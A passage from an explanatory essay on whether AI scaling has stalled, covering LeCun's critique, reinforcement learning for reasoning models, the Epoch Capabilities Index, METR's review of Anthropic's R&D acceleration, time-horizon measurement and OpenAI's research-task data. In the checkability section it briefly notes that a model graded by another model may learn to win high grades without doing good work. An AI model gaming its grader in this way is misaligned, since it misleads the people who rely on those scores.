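The panel's claim about inputs would be wrong if laboratories kept finding enough new text and affordable computation for ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining counts against the claim. But if that progress required an enormous increase in computation, cost may be the next constraint OpenAI faces. The panel wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

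### LeCun's separate objection

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta since he attacked the extinction warnings in 2023, believes that language models are the wrong design for truly advanced AI. His argument would apply even if every scaling law continued to hold indefinitely. Landymore reports that he favours "world models", which learn from data about the physical world instead of from language alone.

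LeCun can accept that a laboratory might reach the floor in the 2022 formula, where a model predicts text as well as anything can. He would still expect that model to fall short of human intelligence, because people know a great deal that they never write down. Small children, for example, learn without reading that a full cup spills when tilted.

The usual reply to LeCun is that predicting text very well requires more than knowledge of words. To predict the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel, a model has to work out who did it. People have also written a lot about everyday objects such as cups. This reply shows only that text contains some knowledge of the world, which LeCun can accept. The disagreement is over whether text contains enough, and scaling laws provide no evidence either way because they measure only error in predicting text.

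LeCun has also argued in talks since 2023 that a model which writes one token at a time will tend to drift into error. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error and the model can never recover from one, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of containing no errors. The assumption that the model can never recover is doubtful. People make mistakes when they write a long proof, but they can reread it and correct them, and reasoning models can do some of this. METR's time horizon also grew from minutes with GPT-4 to hours with GPT-5.2, which would be hard to explain if errors accumulated as the argument assumes.

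LeCun's broader claim has had no such test. A language model that matched people at everything, including reasoning about unfamiliar physical situations, would refute it. But many frontier models already learn from images as well as text, so LeCun could say that a successful model was no longer just a language model. He and his opponents would need to agree beforehand on what still counts as a language model.

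## The case that progress has continued by other means

The prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but over the same period the models went from failing most hard maths problems to solving them. From 2024, laboratories used much more of their computation to train models to solve problems and to let trained models work longer on each one. People who deny that there was a plateau attribute the improvement to this change.

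This explains 2023 to 2025 well. It is harder to apply to 2026, when the prediction error of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly again, because outsiders can't tell how much of the gains came from better pretraining and how much from later stages of training.

### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI kept its recipe secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It starts with a pretrained model and a large stock of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its working. The program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares that reward with the rest of the group:

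A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The laboratory repeats this over many problems.

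A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Training reinforces successful attempts, which more often include habits such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a failed method, so those habits become more common. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with this method alone. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew much longer.

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward equals the average and A is zero. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one right in about 15% of groups of 16, but with a 0.01% chance it does so in about one group in 600. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally. This is part of the case for Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning mostly uses what pretraining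 supplied.

### Buying accuracy with inference compute

A reasoning model can use extra computation to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make several separate attempts. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer 89% of the time, and a reliable checker can then pick it out. Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer, which works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model usually makes the same mistake, extra attempts make that mistake more likely to be chosen.

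In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported results for o1, the company's first reasoning model. GPT-4o averaged 12% on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring system chose among 1,000 attempts. Using 64 times the computation removed about a third of the errors o1 made with single attempts, and using 1,000 times removed nearly three quarters.

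In December 2024, a month after the reports that Orion had disappointed OpenAI, the company announced o3. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, tried it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. An early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. (The version that OpenAI began selling in April 2025 was a different one and scored lower.)

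These results showed that language models were still improving at hard, well-defined problems, and that the last few points of a score can be expensive to gain.

### The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index

To compute the ECI, Epoch AI uses all the scores it has to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can then compare a model scored only on easy tests with one scored only on hard tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

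| Model | Date | ECI | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. After that, the best available score on this index rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress on the index sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. At the recent rate, a year's gain is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and o1.

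The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before o1, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the acceleration. But a date estimated from a handful of leading models could easily be off by that much. Epoch AI got its best fit from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, so the link to reasoning models is better supported than the exact rate of improvement.

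### Three hard tests, from launch to saturation

| Test | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 has harder versions of the grid puzzles in its predecessor. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries. Deep Think is a version of Google's model that uses extra inference compute, so its score reflects both a better model and higher spending.

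ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, each from a different harness (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

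Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. The 37-point gap comes from the added features, which suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble was keeping track of a long game. This partly supports Marcus, who credits added tools with much of the recent improvement. But scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months without those particular features.

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the new set, later solved the one problem no AI had previously solved, and led Epoch to declare the tier saturated.

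The launch score and the latest one therefore come from different sets of problems, but the correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if all those errors had caused Epoch to reject correct answers, a model that scored 5% on the original would have scored only about 9% on the corrected version. A more serious concern is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to a large part of it, while its competitors did not.

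A saturated test can't measure further progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that METR has the same problem with its own tests of public models, whose abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally see a model only when its developer releases it. METR's evaluators worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)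 adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It relied on Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. For a model that never went on sale, the day most employees could use it served as its release date. METR then compared the rate of gain before and after October 2025.

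Since then, AECI scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year."

The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows only for error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimates vary because the index's units are arbitrary. If the last few problems in a test are far harder than assumed, solving them represents more progress than the gain in index points shows.

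A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes such a jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Three later unreleased models help distinguish the two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, and says they finished training between July and October. Brinsa notes that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. Model 2 added little to that case, since it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suspects that this score understates the abilities of Model 2, which Anthropic built for internal use and didn't train in a broad range of skills.

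### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup at Anthropic by October 2026. If the company was improving its models at 1.9 times its old rate, AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. Without AI's help, the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

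The 80% is a subjective estimate for October, not for the whole preceding year. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". One of its researchers told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, though the staff had no agreed view.

Employees themselves gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's output is not the same as the company's. The two figures can be reconciled. If half the time needed to produce a better model is spent waiting for training runs, making the other half 12 times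 as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's claims would be much easier to judge if that analysis showed how the company separates AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and better human ideas.

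Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to exaggerate its pace, but its earlier conduct suggests that it understated it. In August, the public version of an Anthropic report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

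Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. They are therefore less likely to have read their expectations into ambiguous data. A doubling is a reasonable best guess for Anthropic, though outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

### Why public models can still look steady

METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch found. METR is therefore describing a further acceleration, and the public ECI shows no sign of it.

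Part of the answer is that the ECI trend follows the best public model from any developer. Suppose the best model in the world goes from 150 to 165 in a year, its usual pace, while a company that was at 140 catches up with it. The company has gained 25 points. If it used to gain 13 a year, its rate has nearly doubled, but the ECI trend has not changed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

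Unreleased models account for more of the difference. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Public charts will lag as long as companies don't release their best models. Before Mythos Preview, there was little sign of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

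These explanations don't fully resolve the conflict. If the public ECI had grown 1.4 times as fast since October 2025, it would have gained about 22 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra instead of 17, though the comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests. If Anthropic's internal progress was real and other companies are making similar progress, the public ECI should rise by well over 15 points over the next year as these models or their successors go on sale. If it doesn't, METR probably measured one company catching up.

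### The cost objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains require steeply rising amounts of computation. He found in OpenAI's published charts for o1 that raising the AIME score from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute.

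Laboratories could afford such increases at first because they had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. If a hypothetical laboratory spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning, multiplying its reinforcement learning budget by 100 would only about double its total spending, to $200 million, so the increase would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. A second hundredfold increase would bring the total to $10.1 billion and might never happen.

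Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because laboratories are expanding expensive methods from a very low base. He adds that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI programming tools were good enough to help researchers much, which is a sound objection to the claim that AI caused the acceleration of 2024.

Ord is right about the price of each further step, but the price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. ARC Prize at first estimated that o3's cheaper run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $20 a puzzle. The run that scored 87.5% used 172 times the computation, so it would have cost more than $3,000 a puzzle. Little more than a year later, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. The prices developers charge can differ from their costs, and developers had long known what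 kind of puzzle to expect, but a drop of several thousandfold would still be large after generous allowances for both.

METR's finding about computation answers only part of the objection. It means that growth in training computation at Anthropic did not speed up when progress did, but training computation was still growing, and the finding doesn't cover what customers spend on inference. It does count against Popst's explanation for the year since October 2025, because METR had figures for each kind of training and would probably have noticed if one had suddenly expanded.

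Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. METR saw no sign that limits on computation, data or algorithms would stop progress in the twelve months after its assessment, but it was not confident, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. A gain of 5 or 6 points on the public ECI in 2027 would favour Ord's forecast, while a gain of 15 or more would mean he was wrong, at least about the date.

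### The checkability objection

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't judge whether a eulogy is moving or a company should enter a new market. Critics conclude that reasoning models have improved mainly on tasks that can be scored automatically, and that tests exaggerate the progress because they need automatic scoring too.

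OpenAI's first results fit this well. When the company asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they preferred o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports a similar caveat from METR, that Anthropic's acceleration may apply only to "well-specified tasks" that software can grade, and not to messier work.

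But the boundary between tasks that can be scored automatically and those that can't is not fixed. Laboratories can have one model grade another's essay against a written list of criteria, which makes some vague tasks scorable, though the model being trained may learn to get high grades instead of writing well. Some abilities also improve without a checker for that exact task. No program can score how persuasive an argument about British policy is, yet in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI argued more persuasively than champion debaters, partly by writing much more.

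The objection is best taken as a limit on what the scores can show. The ECI, FrontierMath and AECI all use tasks whose answers can be graded. If progress had stopped in some field because nobody can grade the work, these scores would not reveal it. Anyone who claims that AI has improved equally at everything needs evidence from ordinary work.

### Whether reasoning models are a new approach

Reasoning models can be seen as an extension of the earlier approach or as a new one. They are still neural networks that predict the next token, and their training still begins with pretraining, so laboratories may have found another way to use computation within the same approach. But the goal of training has changed from imitating human text to getting the right answer, and a laboratory can now improve a model without any new text.

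*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Models were given many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original pretrained models caught up and often overtook them with hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the models choose good solutions they could already produce.

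Later in 2025, NVIDIA's *ProRL* reported an exception. A small model trained for much longer and on more varied problems solved some that the original model failed at every attempt. The answer may therefore depend on how much reinforcement learning a laboratory does, and by 2026 the leading laboratories were doing far more than either team. The distinction can also matter less to users, because a model that gives the right answer once in 300 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

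Who was right about a wall depends on what "scaling" means. If it means pretraining larger models on more text, reasoning models were something new, and Sutskever was broadly right about 2024 and 2025. If it means turning more computation into more capable neural networks by any method, there was no wall. Marcus can add that automatic checkers and code interpreters are close to the rule-based parts he had said AI needed. His opponents can reply that the checkers are mostly used only during training, and that the finished model's skill is stored in the same kind of weights as before.

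Forecasts that models would stop getting better at hard problems were wrong under either description.

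## Whether higher test scores mean more useful work

Frontier models now pass software tests that would take a skilled person a working day or more. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks from its own staff that would have taken a person two to four hours. Which result is the better guide to a model's usefulness depends on what each one measures.

### How METR computes a time horizon

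METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the average (geometric mean) of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and software scores the attempts.

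METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Under the formula, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a k of 1 has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and an advertiser could truthfully quote either number.

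A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can be reliable on some of them and not on others. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance would find the model much more useful than they would expect from its average success rate.

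The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR times start each task without prior context, as a new employee or freelancer would, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

### The trend, and why the longest measurements became unreliable

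In METR's original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives METR's later estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
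| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The first four rows are from before that correction.)

The speed of the trend depends on the starting date. In January 2026 METR put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest. A forecast that extends the trend for several years therefore depends mostly on which rate it uses.

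To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Lee quotes what David Rein of METR wrote about the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added an estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

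The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and curve. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% in January because METR had changed its tests, not because the model had changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%.

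This makes the latest part of the curve a poor basis for claims about acceleration, but it doesn't cast doubt on the growth since GPT-4. The low end of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than 40 times the high end of the range for GPT-4. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. She concluded that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

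### Longer and vaguer tasks

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update with far longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming.

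In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems. This is very close to a real job, because designing such tests is part of METR's own work. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models also improved at designing tests. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Apparently a design can clear that bar and still not be one METR would use. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A doubling time can't be calculated from grades such as "borderline", so nobody can yet say whether models' judgement is improving more slowly than their programming or only started from further behind.

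### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that its researchers actually wanted done. It reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The rate for launching training runs comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The other figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some figures cover broad categories of work, and others cover particular jobs.

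| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, Infobae reports. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from a fifth of the total to half, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 45% with no improvement in the model. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool.

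OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents are useful. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best programming agents. The survey answers are weak evidence because the question was hypothetical. The heavy use is stronger evidence, even if researchers don't pay for it themselves.

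A tool that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher could do a task in three hours and an agent has a 46% chance of getting it right. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegating saves time on average as long as instructing the agent and checking its work takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. At March's success rate, the limit was about 41 minutes. Many tasks could have become worth delegating between those dates, which may be why use grew so much faster than the success rate.

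### Naam's argument

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like OpenAI's discredit the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success. METR's suite can't measure the newest models, so forecasters estimate these models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This method gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by similar data from Google (about 9 minutes).

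Those ratios compare the best model in the world with whatever the companies' staff were using. When Naam uses the same model on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He gets ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

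Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the real tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index could matter a good deal, because converting index scores to time horizons magnifies small errors. If the ECI rises 15 points a year while horizons double every four months, a five-point error in the index changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two. But it would take an error of about 25 points to explain a 33-fold gap, which is as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

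By the same calculation, a 33-fold advantage would put Anthropic about 20 months ahead of OpenAI, so Anthropic's lead is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders can't use comparable data to rule it out, because Anthropic has published none.

A better objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that can't work, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. If 15% of assignments were like this, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR removes or repairs the broken tasks it finds in its suite, but nobody does that for the tasks people assign in ordinary work.

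Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for October gives an estimate of how much this matters. If the typical task lengths in the two groups are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be about 33 minutes, which is twice as long but leaves most of the gap.

METR's use of outsiders to time its tasks probably explains more. If a researcher who knows the project works five times as fast as a newcomer, a task that METR would call five hours long counts as one hour at OpenAI. Together with the impossible tasks, this would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly threefold. The factor of five is assumed, but METR says that its times probably overstate how long a professional would need in a familiar job.

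Naam's claim about slow progress also depends heavily on the 80% level. In the same fit, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while its 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, close to the rate on METR's tests. These figures are rough, since they rest on two data points for each month and the 80% horizons are for tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But they suggest that agents got much better at fairly long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

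Naam is right that 26.7 hours is not the length of a job one can give a model to do without supervision. His case that real-world progress has been slow is weaker.

### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Evidence from companies other than OpenAI is less favorable. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

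The gap between code and releases could exist even if all the extra code is good. If writing code is 35% of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast raises the number of releases by only 29%. The flat downloads are a separate problem. Machine-written articles and propaganda similarly found few readers.

Experiments on individual programmers have struggled to keep up with changes in AI tools. In a METR trial from early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source developers. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. That result is nearly two years old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any study that times tasks one by one. If four tasks take 50 minutes each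 by hand, and four agents working in parallel take two hours each, every task looks slower but the developer finishes all four 80 minutes sooner.

METR has also tried to measure usefulness in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. Six models, each given up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best two made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

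This test was hard because the models started from a version that volunteers had been improving for almost two years. It also came before GPT-6 Astra. Still, it includes what was spent on failed ideas, which a time horizon leaves out.

AI adoption is growing, but most American firms still don't use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach half. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share could stay the same even if those companies' gains grew.

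### Four explanations of the gap

One explanation is that models are too unreliable. Marcus considers 50% success a low bar and points out that models are still far from exhausting METR's task suite if they must succeed 95% of the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. OpenAI's figures support Marcus here. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work they seem to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

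Test scores may also overstate usefulness because testers choose tasks that software can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: they are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, have few limits on resources, and carry little penalty for a mistake. He concludes that the benchmark is almost worthless as a guide to whether AI will transform work. That goes too far, because success on OpenAI's real tasks also rose quickly in 2026. But METR itself found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

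OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work fits this explanation poorly. If checkability were the main problem, agents should do best at code and worst at communication, but OpenAI found nearly the opposite. One possible reason is that researchers notice a broken server immediately but accept a mediocre memo.

Companies may also be slow to adopt tools that already work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, similarly argues that another record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Slow adoption could explain the Census figures, but not the gap inside OpenAI, where researchers use agents all day and the agents still fail at most of the longer tasks.

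The remaining explanation is that human review is the limit, because agents can produce work faster than people can read it, approve it and decide what to do next. OpenAI warned in a September report that its overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Slow review would explain the gap between code and releases, but so would poor quality in much of the new code.

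More benchmark scores won't separate these explanations. Each would leave different traces in data that companies could collect.

| Explanation | What one would find if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | Agents often fail even short, routine tasks, after someone removes the impossible ones |
| Tests chosen for easy scoring | Experts reject many answers that the scoring software accepts |
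| Slow adoption | Firms that get the tools early, by lottery, soon produce and earn more than the rest |
| Human review | Finished work piles up, and hiring reviewers increases releases |

OpenAI could provide part of this by giving each new model the same sample of old research tasks. That would also remove the doubt about changes in what researchers delegate. Naam wants every laboratory, starting with Anthropic, to publish data at least as detailed as OpenAI's. The last two rows would require experiments in ordinary companies, where a delay in review or a cautious manager may matter more than the model.

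## Whether pressure to release crowds out research

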